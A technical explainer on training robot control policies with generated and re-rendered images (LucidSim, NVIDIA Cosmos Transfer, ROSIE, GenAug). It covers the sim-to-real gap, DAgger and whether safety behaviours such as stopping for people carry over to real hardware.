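# Training Robots on Generated Images and the Transfer of Safe Behaviour to Real Hardware

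## Robot policies, camera images and the gap between simulation and reality

Sim-to-real transfer means training a robot's control program in a computer simulation and then running it on a physical robot. For a long time, the images used to train camera-based programs came from real cameras or graphics engines. Some research groups and companies now also use images from generative models, which can make pictures and videos from text. Here, a *rendered image* is one that a conventional graphics engine computes from a 3D scene, and a *generated image* is one that a generative model has made or altered. *Re-rendering* means using a generative model to turn simulator output into a realistic image while trying to keep the scene's geometry.

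### What a policy receives and what it does

A policy is the learned program that turns a robot's observations into actions, and an observation is whatever the policy receives at one moment. Both can be quite small. Miller, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot*, trained a walking policy for Spot, a four-legged robot from the company Boston Dynamics. Fifty times a second the policy receives 48 numbers: the velocity and rotation of the body, the direction of gravity, the speed the operator has asked for, the angle and velocity of each of twelve joints, and the policy's own previous action. It returns twelve numbers, one per joint. A fixed formula turns each of them into a motor torque:

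τ = k_p(σa + q_d − q) − k_d q̇

Here a is the policy's output, σ a scaling factor, q_d the joint's default angle, q its measured angle and q̇ its measured velocity. The formula acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards a target angle, with a damper to stop it from swinging past.

Spot's walking policy uses no camera. A camera greatly increases the amount of input a policy must process, since even a small colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds about 150,000 numbers. Some policies, called vision-language-action models, also take a written instruction as part of the observation. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes these models as mapping observations and instructions to robot actions.

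Joint readings are easy to simulate because the simulator already stores every joint angle; the programmer copies the value and adds some noise. Depth, the distance from the camera to the nearest surface at each pixel, takes a little more work but depends only on the shapes in the scene and the camera's position. Simulated depth still doesn't match real readings exactly, because real sensors lose readings on shiny surfaces and suffer from stray light. Colour also depends on what every surface is made of, where every lamp is, how light bounces between surfaces, and how the lens and sensor alter the image. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a survey by Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025), lists lens flare, colour fringing and rolling-shutter distortion among the effects that simple renderers omit. Somebody also has to build the scene. In *Learning Visual Parkour from Generated Images*, Yu, Yang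 and colleagues (2024) judge it prohibitively expensive to make detailed, varied content by hand at the scale robots need.

For these reasons many roboticists avoid colour and train on depth, but depth images record shape and little else. *Physical AI for Intralogistics* (Abi Hana, Zaitouni and colleagues, 2026) describes this limitation in conventional warehouse robots, whose perception is largely geometric. Their maps mark an obstacle as occupied cells, with no information about what it is or how it will move, so a pallet and a crouching worker can fill the same cells.

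### The visual gap and the physical gap

The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between how a policy behaves in simulation and how it behaves on the real robot. Aljalbout and colleagues distinguish this gap from its cause, the mismatch between the two worlds. They measure the gap as |J_sim(π) − J_real(π)|, where J is the average total reward of policy π. To measure the mismatch in perception, one puts the robot in the same state in both worlds, compares the sensor readings, and averages the differences over the states that occur in reality. A policy that is insensitive to the mismatch can still behave the same way in both worlds.

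The *visual gap* is the part of the sim-to-real gap caused by differences between training images and real camera images. For example, a warehouse robot trained on evenly lit rendered images might drive towards an open loading door in the late afternoon, when sunlight flares across the lens and reflects off the floor. The geometry is the same as in simulation, but the image is unlike any in the training set, and the policy may steer around a bright patch or fail to detect a trolley standing in it.

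The rest of the gap between simulation and reality is physical, and would remain even if every image were perfect. Friction contributes to it because patches of ground that look alike can differ in grip, so nobody can reliably infer grip from appearance alone, as *QuadVerse* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out. Simulated contact can also be inaccurate. *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from Shanghai AI Laboratory, gives the example of a simulator with slightly soft contacts, in which a part slides into a tight socket where the real part would bind. Delay is another source, so Miller and colleagues measured how long Spot took to confirm a command and held back each simulated action by 5 milliseconds to match. *Learning-based legged locomotion* (2024) notes that a simulated motor, unlike a real one, can deliver whatever torque the policy commands. In their early deployments, Miller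 and colleagues saw less torque than they expected and joints that overshot their targets. *Sim-to-Real* (2018), a paper on a small four-legged robot called Minitaur, describes a related fault, in which motor settings that are stable in simulation make the real motors oscillate.

The visual and physical parts of the gap affect each other. Chen and colleagues write the torque as τ = A(π(s, I)), where I is the camera image, s the robot's internal readings, π the policy and A the response of the motors. An error in I changes the command, an error in A changes the motion, and the motion determines where the camera points next. Stopping for a person depends on all of these steps. At Spot's rate of fifty actions a second, a robot moving at 2 metres per second travels 4 centimetres between actions, not counting any delay or slipping of the feet. Generated images affect only I. In a re-rendering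 pipeline the physics engine still computes every force, so a policy trained on flawless images can still learn a wrong braking distance.

### How policies learn, and where their images come from

In reinforcement learning, the policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. Formally, it maximises the expected value of Σ γᵗ r_t, where r_t is the reward at step t and γ, a number below one, makes later rewards count for less. The Spot policy gained reward for following the commanded speed and lost some for slipping feet, hard landings and high torque; an episode ended if the body or any part of a leg other than the foot touched the ground. Developers train policies in simulation because the method often needs millions of attempts and because random trial and error on hardware can be dangerous, as Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) observe in *Domain Randomization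 for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*. This affects safety in two ways. Training does not encourage caution that the reward leaves out, and the policy may learn to exploit errors in the simulator, which can fail badly on a real machine.

In teacher-student imitation, a teacher policy first learns with *privileged information*, meaning facts such as the exact height of the terrain that a simulator can supply but a real robot lacks. A student policy, which receives only what the real sensors will provide, then learns to copy the teacher's actions. If the student errs with probability ε at each step on situations the teacher visits, the gap between its performance and the teacher's can grow as T²ε over T steps, because one mistake can lead to a situation where the student has no examples and errs again. The usual remedy is DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), in which the student acts, the teacher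 labels the situations the student reached, and training resumes on the enlarged dataset. Under suitable assumptions, the gap then grows roughly in proportion to T. Yu and colleagues used this method in LucidSim to train a robot dog on generated images. The student learns caution only from its teacher, so if the teacher never learned to stop for people, more realistic images will not teach the student to do so.

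Domain randomization, the older approach to the visual gap, varies the training images widely instead of making them realistic. Tobin and colleagues varied the textures, lights, camera position and clutter on the table in every training image, and painted objects with random colours, gradients and checker patterns. Developers hope that with enough variety the real world will look like one more variation. They also randomize physical settings; Miller and colleagues drew the static friction of the ground at random between 0.3 and 1.0. Training optimizes average performance over all the variations, which is a drawback for safety because a condition that turns up once in a thousand episodes contributes about a thousandth of the average, however serious the failure it causes.

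Gaussian splatting rebuilds a real place from photographs. Kerbl, Kopanas and colleagues (2023), in *3D Gaussian Splatting for Real-Time Radiance Field Rendering*, start with ordinary pictures of a static scene and a rough cloud of points computed from them. Each point becomes a small blob with a position, a stretched shape, an opacity and a colour that can change with the viewing angle. An optimiser adjusts the blobs, adding or removing some, until they reproduce the photographs. The scenes in the paper took between one and five million blobs. To draw a new view, the program projects the blobs onto the image, sorts them by distance and blends their colours from front to back. The result can look very like a photograph, which makes the method useful for building a *digital twin*, a simulated copy of a particular place. But the optimiser only matches the blobs to pictures, and Chen and colleagues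 warn that the surfaces implied by the blobs may be inaccurate and unsuitable for computing collisions. A simulator therefore needs a separate solid model of the walls and floor. If this model doesn't line up with the blobs, the robot can bump into something a few centimetres from where the image shows it.

Text-to-image diffusion models work by removing noise. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a picture in many small steps until only noise remains, and a network learns to undo the steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, train the network to make ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² small on average, where x_t is the picture after t steps of noise, ε is the noise and ε_θ is the network's estimate of it. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and applies the learned steps in reverse. A caption,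 converted into numbers, enters the network at every step and steers the result. Rombach and colleagues run the process on a compressed version of the image, which saves a great deal of computation, and decompress the result at the end. Because the training goal doesn't involve a simulator, a model prompted with "a warehouse aisle" will draw a plausible aisle, but its shelves may not stand where the physics engine has put them. Re-rendering methods have to supply that constraint separately.

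### Safety-relevant behaviour

Safety-relevant behaviour is behaviour whose failure can injure people or damage the robot or its surroundings. Three examples recur in the following sections: avoiding collisions, keeping clear of people, and recognising dangerous objects or instructions.

Avoiding collisions, keeping clear of people and recognising danger require different information from an image. To avoid a collision, a policy needs to detect an object and its distance, and depth alone is often enough. To keep clear of people, it must also tell them from objects, since a person needs a wider margin than a pallet and may step sideways. Aljalbout and colleagues note that simulated humans are usually simplified agents with preset movements, and a policy can come to rely on their predictability. Better images cannot fix this problem. Recognising danger requires knowing what things are and how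 they behave. The shape of a bottle does not show that it holds bleach, and an instruction to put a plastic bowl on a hot stove is harmful only because plastic melts. Obeying such common-sense limits is called *semantic safety*. It depends heavily on colour, labels and context, which a generative model fills in by itself.

Generated images attract roboticists partly because dangerous situations are so hard to record. Real recordings contain few near misses, and Yu and colleagues call real data an unreliable source of failures that cause injury or harm. Staging these events means putting a person in front of a moving machine or breaking the machine. *Physical AI* compares real and simulated data and notes that developers can stage rare and dangerous states in simulation and replay them on demand. Ordinary simulators already allow this. A generative model adds images realistic enough to train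 a policy that uses a colour camera, with as many variations of clothing, lighting and clutter as the developer describes.

### Three questions to keep apart

In *zero-shot transfer*, a policy trained on generated images runs on a real robot with no training on real data from the task. This is the strictest test of whether the policy can complete tasks on real hardware. The usual measure is the success rate, the fraction of attempted trials that succeed.

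The success rate is a poor guide to whether the policy's safety-relevant behaviour transfers too. Aljalbout and colleagues caution that two policies with the same rate can fail in different ways, some of them critical. For example, two delivery robots might each finish 95 runs out of 100, but one stops short of its goal in the other five while the second hits somebody's ankle. A run can also count as a success even if the robot passed a hand's breadth from a child on its way to the goal. And if a person steps into the path in only one run of every hundred, a policy that doesn't respond to people at all lowers its success rate by at most one percentage point.

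Tests run in generated scenes may not predict real behaviour, even for a policy trained entirely on real images. The test scene may come from an image generator or from a *world model*, here a video model that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after given actions. Wang and colleagues write that visual plausibility does not demonstrate that the model captures the effects of a robot's actions. A common check is the sim-to-real correlation coefficient. Researchers score several policies both in simulation and on the real robot, then compute the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of scores. A value near 1 means that policies that do better in simulation also tend to do better in reality, while a value near 0 means the simulated scores offer little guidance. Even a perfect correlation does not show that the simulated scores match the real ones. If the generated scenes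 made every policy's collision rate look ten times lower than it really is, the coefficient would still be exactly 1. Someone could still use those scores to choose the best of several policies, but they would badly mislead someone deciding whether any of the policies should work near people.

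## How a text prompt and a simulated scene become a camera image

A generated training image has to look like a photograph while keeping every step, wall and box where the simulator puts it. Yu and colleagues developed an early method for this in 2024, LucidSim, and used it to train a robot dog. They describe the result as the first parkour policy trained entirely in simulation on generated images. In later systems with larger video models, the simulator still supplies the shapes and a generative model supplies the appearance.

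Suppose LucidSim's simulated robot dog is standing at the foot of a staircase. MuJoCo, the physics engine that LucidSim uses, stores the staircase as plain blocks, sometimes with walls at the sides. The scene contains no stone, moss or sunlight, and LucidSim has to turn it into an image that a cheap colour camera on the dog might record.

### Writing the prompts

The appearance of each image starts as a text description written by ChatGPT. Yu and colleagues requested these descriptions in batches of 20 to 30 and collected about a thousand for each task. Their request, which they call a meta-prompt, had a title, details such as weather, time of day, lighting and cultural sites, and a closing question that specified a fixed, machine-readable format for the answers. Editing a thousand descriptions by hand was impractical, so they edited the meta-prompt instead. They generated a few images, checked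 them and revised the wording until the images were consistently reasonable.

One description for the stairs has separate foreground and background text. The foreground text describes steps made of small, smooth pebbles, with cracks and discoloration. The background text describes red and yellow stone walls and wrought-iron railings draped with climbing roses. It also mentions a street musician's melody, which a picture can't show, and an occasional cyclist. A cyclist could appear in the picture even though there is none in the simulated scene.

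LucidSim needs so many descriptions because reusing one produces near-identical images. Yu and colleagues noticed this early on. They also found little diversity among images from the same prompt when they compared them using CLIP, a network that converts pictures into lists of numbers so that similar pictures get similar numbers. Each image starts from different random noise, but the noise only determines what the other inputs leave open. If the simulator fixes the shapes and the text fixes the materials, setting and light, little can vary except the arrangement of the pebbles and the pattern of the cracks.

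Many image generators also exaggerate the effect of the text, which reduces variety further. At each denoising step, the program estimates the noise once with the caption (ε_c) and once without it (ε_u), then combines the two:

ε = ε_u + β(ε_c − ε_u)

When β is greater than 1, the picture moves further towards what the caption typically implies. *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Rao and Agrawala, 2023) notes that Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, depends on this technique for high-quality images. The drawback for robot training is that a policy shown the same pebbled steps a thousand times may learn to recognise pebbles instead of steps.

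### Tying the picture to the simulated scene

For each frame, MuJoCo also produces masks that show which pixels belong to which kind of object. LucidSim pairs each piece of text with a mask, so the words about pebbles affect only the pixels inside the outline of the staircase, and the words about walls and roses affect only the rest. The masks restrict cross-attention, the part of the network through which the words of a prompt influence the image.

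A mask gives the outline of the whole staircase, and a depth map shows where one step ends and the next begins. To make the depth map, the program takes the distance to the surface at each pixel, inverts it so that near surfaces have high values, and rescales the result to the same range in every image. The rescaling discards absolute size, since a staircase twice as large seen from twice as far away would produce the same map. The outlines still come out right, because both staircases would look the same in a camera image. But the map doesn't indicate how big the generator should make a pebble or a brick.

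The depth map enters the generator through ControlNet, an add-on network that Zhang and colleagues designed. Text-to-image models learn from billions of images, while the largest datasets that pair pictures with something like depth or human pose often hold only about 100,000. Retraining a whole model on so few examples can make it forget much of what it has learned. Zhang and colleagues therefore freeze the original network, copy part of it, and train only the copy and its connections. For one block of the network, the calculation is:

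y_c = F(x; Θ) + Z₂(F(x + Z₁(c); Θ_c))

Here x is the block's usual input and c is the depth map, converted into a form the network can use. F is the block, Θ its frozen weights and Θ_c the weights of the trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple layers, called zero convolutions, whose weights all start at zero. When training begins, the second term is therefore zero, and the model produces the same images as before. The first update can still move the final layer's weights away from zero, because the rate of change of an output w·h with respect to w is h, which is generally not zero even when w is.

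Zhang and colleagues copy Stable Diffusion's middle block and the twelve blocks of its encoder (the first half of the network), and add the copies' outputs to the second half. They train with the ordinary noise-prediction loss, using the depth map as an extra input, and blank out half of the captions at random so that the network learns to recognise content from the map itself. The model starts to follow the conditioning image suddenly. In one run it drew good pictures but ignored that image for thousands of steps, then began to follow it at around step 6,100.

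This training loss measures only how well the network removes noise, and has no term that compares the depth of the finished picture with the map. The network follows the map because doing so helped it reconstruct the training photographs, so the finished image usually matches the simulator's geometry but is not guaranteed to.

For the staircase, LucidSim combines an existing depth ControlNet with SDXL Turbo, a fast image generator that can produce a reasonable picture in one denoising step. Quality improves up to eight or ten steps and then starts to decline. Yu and colleagues chose six as a compromise between quality and speed.

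### How strongly to enforce the geometry

Multiplying the second term of the ControlNet formula by a number s adjusts how strongly the depth map influences the image. Setting s = 0 gives an ordinary text-to-image model, and larger values make the image follow the map more closely. Yu and colleagues generated the same scenes at several strengths and found a trade-off between accurate geometry and rich detail.

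When the conditioning is too weak, the image doesn't match the simulated scene. The generator might draw the edge of a step a few centimetres too high, or five steps where the simulator has four. The teacher policy still chooses its actions based on the simulator's terrain, so the student would learn to lift its foot at the wrong moment for the staircase it sees.

When the conditioning is too strong, the edges line up but the image loses variety and fine detail. Yu and colleagues attribute this to over-constraint. It probably happens because the ControlNet learned from depth maps made by MiDaS, a network that estimates depth from ordinary photographs. A photograph of a cluttered courtyard produces a cluttered depth map. The depth map of a few MuJoCo blocks is almost empty, so the image that fits it best is an almost empty courtyard.

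The railings and roses in the prompt have no counterpart in the simulator, so they can appear only if the conditioning is loose enough for the generator to add things. Conditioning that loose would also let it add the cyclist or paint over a real obstacle. Yu and colleagues list loss of detail as a limitation of the method and suggest that looser control would help, but this would require some way to tell harmless additions from ones that should change what the robot does.

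### From one image to seven frames

The dog's policy receives the last seven camera frames, which cover 140 milliseconds, because timing the dog's jumps requires information about motion. LucidSim generates only the first image and moves its pixels to make the other six, a technique Yu and colleagues call Dreams In Motion. Generating all seven separately would be slow, and their details would flicker from one image to the next.

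The movement of each pixel between frames is called optical flow. In real video, a program has to estimate it, but a simulator can calculate it exactly from the shape of the scene and the motion of the camera. In standard notation, the colour at pixel u of frame k is:

I_k(u) = I_0(π(K(R_k z_k(u) K⁻¹ũ + t_k)))

The formula works from the inside out. ũ is the pixel's position written as three coordinates, and K describes the camera's lens. Multiplying K⁻¹ũ by the simulated depth z_k(u) gives the 3D point visible at that pixel. The rotation R_k and shift t_k give this point's position relative to the camera in the first frame. K and π then project the point back onto the image, and the program copies the colour there. The optical flow is the difference between the two pixel positions.

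For example, suppose the dog walks straight ahead and covers 10 centimetres during the six frames, which is about how far it would go at 0.8 metres per second, the top speed used in the teacher's training. A pebble on a step that starts 1 metre away, 100 pixels from the centre of the image, ends up 111 pixels from the centre. A rose on a wall 10 metres away moves from 100 pixels to only 101. The policy can use this difference to estimate how close the step is.

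Dreams In Motion made video generation 6.5 times faster. In a test on hurdles, the hardest task, policies trained on warped frames performed about as well as policies trained on separately generated ones. The speedup saves a lot of time because each round of DAgger, in which the teacher corrects the student's own attempts, involves 1,000 runs of up to 600 steps, or up to 600,000 frames. Only about 86,000 of those have to come from the image generator. During these rounds the simulation must wait for each new image, since the student can't choose an action without it.

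The formula assumes the scene stands still, so a person walking past would need a separate motion calculation. Reflections also move incorrectly, because the warp carries them with the surface they fall on. A surface that comes into view after the first frame has no colour to copy. These errors are probably small over a tenth of a second.

After seven frames the process starts again with a new appearance, so the pebbled courtyard might suddenly become a granite staircase in an alley of tea houses. Yu and colleagues warn on the project's web page that the images may be very flashy. These abrupt changes are acceptable for a policy with only 140 milliseconds of memory. They would be a problem when training a robot to remember that somebody has just walked behind a shelf, which requires several seconds of consistent video.

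The finished example consists of the seven frames, the dog's joint readings and the teacher's action, which is computed from the exact height of the terrain. The prompt does not affect the action, so the action is the same whether the prompt describes the steps as pebble or granite.

### Re-rendering whole simulated videos

The chip company NVIDIA developed a second method with its Cosmos Transfer models, which generate a whole video at once. *Cosmos-Transfer1* (2025) adds ControlNet branches to a video diffusion model, one for each kind of control video. A blurred copy of the original video preserves colours and rough shapes while the model changes the textures. An edge video preserves outlines but lets the colours change, and a depth video preserves the 3D shape of the scene. A segmentation video, in which each object is a flat patch of colour, preserves only the layout.

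The colours in the segmentation video are random, so they don't indicate what each object is. If a simulated person appears as a green patch, the model receives the outline of a separate object and has to infer from its shape and the text prompt that it should draw a person.

A user can combine these controls and vary their strength across the picture and over time. The model adds up the branches as Σ w_i(x, y, t)·h_i, where h_i is the output of branch i and w_i is its weight at that place and moment. If the weights at any point add up to more than one, the program scales them down. A developer could keep a robot's gripper close to its original edges while letting the model change the wall behind it almost freely. This is more flexible than LucidSim's single strength setting, though someone still has to decide which parts of the scene matter.

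*World Simulation with Video Foundation Models for Physical AI* (2025) describes NVIDIA's next version, Cosmos Transfer 2.5, which is 3.5 times smaller than its predecessor and follows the controls more closely. To test how well it follows them, NVIDIA ran it on 600 videos and compared the edges, depth and object regions extracted from the inputs and outputs. The edge score was 0.49 out of 1 with edge control alone and 0.19 with depth control alone. The depth error was 0.70 under depth control and 0.59 under blur control, so blur control preserved depth better than a depth map did. Some of this error may come from the programs that extract the edges and depth, but a matching depth map is still weak evidence that the outlines of objects are in the right place.

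The score for object regions has a weakness that matters for safety. It measures how much each region in the original overlaps with the matching region in the generated video, and Cosmos Transfer 2.5 averaged between 0.71 and 0.76. *Cosmos-Transfer1* describes a procedure for this score that first discards any pair overlapping by less than 0.1, to remove false matches. Under this procedure, a pedestrian who vanished completely from the generated video would drop out of the average without lowering it.

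Long videos are also difficult because Cosmos Transfer 2.5 makes them in chunks of 93 frames, each continuing from the last, so small faults build up. In NVIDIA's test on 17 videos lasting between 30 seconds and two minutes, quality fell much less than with the older model. LucidSim avoids this buildup by starting afresh every seven frames, but this makes the video less continuous.

Abi Hana and colleagues used Cosmos Transfer 2.5 to prepare training data for a warehouse robot. They recorded 845 episodes, about 133,000 frames, in a digital twin of their test facility. The model then made a photorealistic copy of every episode, matched frame by frame, and they trained the robot's basic navigation policy on an equal mixture of originals and copies. The actions needed no changes because the robot followed the same path in both. This works well for recorded episodes, but the researchers trained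 the last part of the policy by reinforcement learning, directly in the digital twin. In reinforcement learning the robot's choices determine what it sees next, so there was no finished video to convert.

A newer model, Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer, can generate images while the policy is acting. NVIDIA presented it in *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026). The simulator still calculates all the physics. It sends the model a depth, edge, segmentation or blurred image, and the model returns four camera frames. The policy uses these frames to choose its next actions, the simulator carries them out, and the loop repeats.

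To make this fast enough, NVIDIA started with a slow model that takes 50 denoising steps and uses both past and future frames in a clip. They first retrained it to use only past frames, then trained a student model to reach nearly the same result in four steps. Finally, they had the student generate long sequences and trained it on its own output so that it could cope with its earlier mistakes. The student generates four frames in about 0.4 seconds on one NVIDIA GB200 processor, or roughly 10 frames per second, and further optimisation raised this to almost 16 in one configuration. The general Cosmos 3 model that NVIDIA used for comparison takes 43 seconds to produce a block of 120 frames, which is far too long for a policy that needs the images before it can act.

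The student is faster but somewhat less accurate than the slow model. Its edge score is 0.34, compared with 0.47 for the slow model, and its depth error is 0.62 instead of 0.53. It still follows the controls better than the general Cosmos 3 model, which has an edge score of 0.21 and a depth error of 0.84.

NVIDIA tested the loop with a simulated humanoid robot that had to pick up an apple and put it on a plate. The policy had already learned from 402 real demonstrations, and NVIDIA used the generated images only for testing. One version of the policy completed 27 of 32 attempts with generated images and 22 of 32 with images from NVIDIA's conventional renderer, but NVIDIA had tuned the text prompt using that version and the same starting positions. Across all six versions tested, the policy completed 117 of 192 attempts with generated images and 114 of 192 with conventional ones. The policy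 could work with the generated images, but there is little sign that they improved its performance overall.

The depth settings in this test also limit what the generated images can show. NVIDIA scaled the depth map to cover distances from 15 to 90 centimetres, which suits an apple on a table. A person standing 2 metres away would be beyond that range and probably leave no distinct shape in the map, so nothing in the map would lead the model to draw a person there. Testing whether the robot stops for people would require a wider range, which would leave less of the scale for the apple.

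### Editing photographs of real robots

The third route starts with real camera images and changes parts of them. Two systems from February 2023 established it. *Scaling Robot Learning with Semantically Imagined Experience* (Yu, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of them, ROSIE, which draws on 130,000 demonstrations that Google had collected with 13 robots over 17 months. ROSIE creates new versions of such recordings by replacing objects and backgrounds in them.

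In one example, a recording shows a robot arm putting a drink can into a drawer. A segmentation program finds the drawer, the arm and the can in every frame. ROSIE excludes the arm and the can from the area to be edited, and an image generator replaces the rest of the drawer with a metal sink. ROSIE also changes the written instruction but leaves the robot's recorded actions unchanged. A policy trained on these edited recordings put cans into a real sink in six of ten attempts, although its training data contained no real sinks. The language model GPT-3 can propose the objects to add, so people don't have to write each prompt.

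*GenAug* (Chen, Kiami and colleagues, 2023) used much less data, with ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, all recorded in one place. A person gives each demonstration by clicking on the points where the robot's suction cup should pick up an object and put it down. GenAug makes 100 altered versions of every demonstration. It changes an object's colour or material by repainting the object inside its original outline, guided by the depth image. To replace a basket with a bucket, it renders a plain 3D model of a bucket from the camera's viewpoint and then paints that, which keeps the perspective correct.

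GenAug can also add clutter to the table. It removes any new object whose bounding box in the image overlaps with the item to be picked up or its destination, but it doesn't check the space the arm passes through on the way. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the original movement won't hit the added objects. If GenAug paints a glass between the pick and place points, the training example may teach the robot to move its arm through the glass.

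ROSIE edits each frame separately, so an added object can change appearance from one frame to the next. GenAug has the same limitation. Yu and colleagues saw no drop in performance from this in the ROSIE experiments, at least with the policy they used. Cosmos Transfer 2.5 can now do the same kind of editing on whole videos. In one NVIDIA experiment, it made five new versions of each of 100 recordings of a two-armed robot, using edge control across the picture and blur control on the robot. The new versions kept the original actions.

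### How the routes compare

The table below compares the methods as their developers used them. "Real images" means only images from the robot's own task, because every generator had already learned from real pictures or videos.

| Method | What keeps the geometry in place | Source of the action labels | Real images needed | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LucidSim | Depth and masks guide the first image without guaranteeing it; exact optical flow moves it through the next six frames | A teacher policy that receives the simulator's terrain | No | One generated image for every seven frames |
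| Cosmos Transfer 2.5 on simulated video | Edge, blur, depth or segmentation videos guide the result without guaranteeing it | Actions recorded in the simulator | No | Works on recorded video, in chunks of 93 frames |
| Cosmos3-Nano-Sim-Transfer | One control video from the simulator guides the result without guaranteeing it | The simulator could supply them; the published test used a policy that was already trained | Not for making the images | About 10 frames per second, or almost 16 when optimised |
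| ROSIE | The edit should leave everything outside the mask as photographed; only text and surroundings guide the inside | Copied from real demonstrations | Yes | Too slow to run during training |
| GenAug | Depth and masks guide the edited objects; protected areas keep their place | Copied from real demonstrations | Yes | About 30 seconds per scene |

Whether a method can teach a robot to behave safely depends largely on where its action labels come from. Suppose a developer wants a robot arm to stop when a hand reaches across the table. ROSIE could paint a hand into an existing recording, but the recorded arm would keep moving, so the edited example would teach the policy to ignore the hand. The developer would also have to replace the actions, or else record a person stopping the arm. In a simulator, the developer can add a hand to the table and have the teacher choose a new action, provided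 the teacher has learned to stop. The generator must then draw a hand where the simulator placed one, or the policy will learn to stop for no visible reason.

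## A walking robot trained on generated images and tested on real stairs and hurdles

Yu and colleagues trained a walking policy on LucidSim's generated images and ran it on a Go1, a four-legged robot made by the Chinese company Unitree. The robot carried a cheap colour webcam, and its policy had not been trained on any real images before the first trial. It had to walk up to an orange traffic cone, follow a soccer ball, climb over hurdles and climb stairs. The trials are fairly good evidence that a robot can learn from generated images to recognise a solid object in its path. They give little evidence about stopping or keeping clear of people, because the teacher policy it learned from was never trained to do either.

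### A teacher that receives the terrain

The teacher is a policy that learned by reinforcement learning, using the method of an earlier project called Extreme Parkour. It receives a height map of the ground around the robot, so it never has to interpret an image. Its largest positive reward is

1.5 · min(⟨v, d̂⟩, v_cmd)

where v is the robot's velocity, d̂ is the direction it should be heading in and v_cmd is the commanded speed. Moving the right way earns more reward up to the commanded speed and nothing extra beyond it. Collisions carry the heaviest penalty, with a weight of 10. Smaller penalties discourage the robot from stepping on edges, tilting its body or changing its actions abruptly.

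Yu and colleagues also varied the physics during the teacher's training. They added up to 3 kilograms to the robot, moved its centre of mass by up to 20 centimetres, pushed it at random and let the strength of its motors range from 80% to 120% of normal. The student copies movements that already work despite these changes, which helps with the physical part of the sim-to-real gap.

The collision penalty encourages the teacher to clear a hurdle instead of running into it. The simulated terrain contains no people, and nothing in the reward concerns them. The commanded forward speed was always between 0.3 and 0.8 metres per second, so the teacher didn't practise standing still on command.

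### Why the teacher's examples were not enough

The student is a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, and it runs 50 times a second on an NVIDIA Jetson computer. Its memory holds seven frames, or about 140 milliseconds, which is too short for some jumps. Yu and colleagues estimate that a wide gap needs about 400 milliseconds, and they left wide gaps out of the tasks.

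To train the student, Yu and colleagues first recorded runs by several copies of the teacher, including half-trained versions that still made mistakes, and then generated images for these runs. The fully trained teacher supplied the correct action for every situation in them. The half-trained versions got the robot into awkward positions, so the student had some examples of how to recover.

Even so, the student succeeded only 15% of the time, according to MIT News' *Can robots learn from machine dreams?* (2024), and four times as much teacher data barely helped. It made hardly any progress on the hurdles. This is probably because teachers and students make different mistakes. A half-trained teacher may lift a foot too late, but it has a height map, so it will never mistake a shadow for a step. The student can, and the teacher's runs contain no examples of what to do next.

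DAgger fills this hole by letting the student make its own mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give the algorithm as follows:

1. Start with an empty dataset D and any student policy π̂₁.
2. In round i, run the policy π_i = β_i π* + (1 − β_i) π̂_i, which gives control to the teacher π* for a fraction β_i of the time and to the student for the rest.
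3. For every situation s that comes up, record the action π*(s) that the teacher would have taken there.
4. Add these examples to D and train the next student, π̂_{i+1}, on everything in D.
5. After the last round, keep the student that performs best in a validation test.

In the simplest version of DAgger, the teacher has full control in the first round (β₁ = 1) and none afterwards. Ross and colleagues found that this often works best. LucidSim used a similar procedure, with three rounds of DAgger after the initial recordings. In each round, the student trained for 70 passes over all the data collected so far.

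Ross and colleagues also prove a bound on how badly the student can do. Let J be the total cost of a run of T steps, with each step costing between 0 and 1. Imagine that the student controls the first part of a run and the teacher controls the rest. Giving the student one more step changes the expected cost only if it chooses a different action from the teacher. Suppose it does so with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, and that one wrong action adds at most u to the cost of the rest of the run once the teacher has taken over again. Each extra step then adds at most uε, and giving the student all T steps yields

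J(student) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε

For a student trained only on the teacher's runs, the corresponding term is T²ε, with ε measured in situations the teacher reaches. How much DAgger improves on this depends on u, which depends on whether the teacher could repair the mistake. A LucidSim run lasts up to 600 steps, or 12 seconds. If the student errs once in a thousand steps and each error adds at most 5 to the cost, its errors add at most 5 × 600 × 0.001 = 3 in total. But a fall can ruin the rest of the run, so u may be as large as 600, which raises the bound to 360, the same as T²ε. DAgger's guarantee is therefore weakest for irreversible mistakes, which include most accidents, although a student may do far better than the bound.

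In LucidSim, success rose to 88% when the student collected its own data and the dataset doubled in size, according to MIT News. Yu and colleagues attribute most of the final performance to this stage. The same stage also improved the policy they trained with domain randomization, though that policy levelled off at a lower score. Training on generated images without the student's own mistakes would not have produced a usable robot.

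### Trials on the real robot

Yu and colleagues compared the LucidSim policy with two others on the Go1. One was trained on rendered images with domain randomization. The terrain in these images changed colour, texture, shininess and lighting every seven frames, as often as LucidSim changed its generated scenes. The cone kept its normal appearance so that the policy could use it as a landmark. The other policy used depth-camera readings from up to 2 metres away. A trial counted as a success if the robot reached the object or got past the obstacle.

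| Task | LucidSim | Depth camera | Domain randomization | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic cone | 100% | 80% | 70% | 20 |
| Soccer ball | 85% | 65% | 35% | 20 |
| Dark hurdle | 86.7% | 86.7% | 26.7% | 15 |
| Light hurdles | 73.3% | 80% | 40% | 15 |
| Stairs | 100% | 100% | 50% | 10 |

In total, the LucidSim policy succeeded in 71 of 80 trials, the depth policy in 64, and the randomized policy in 36. The percentages per task are rough because each had only 10 to 20 trials, but the randomized policy came last on every task.

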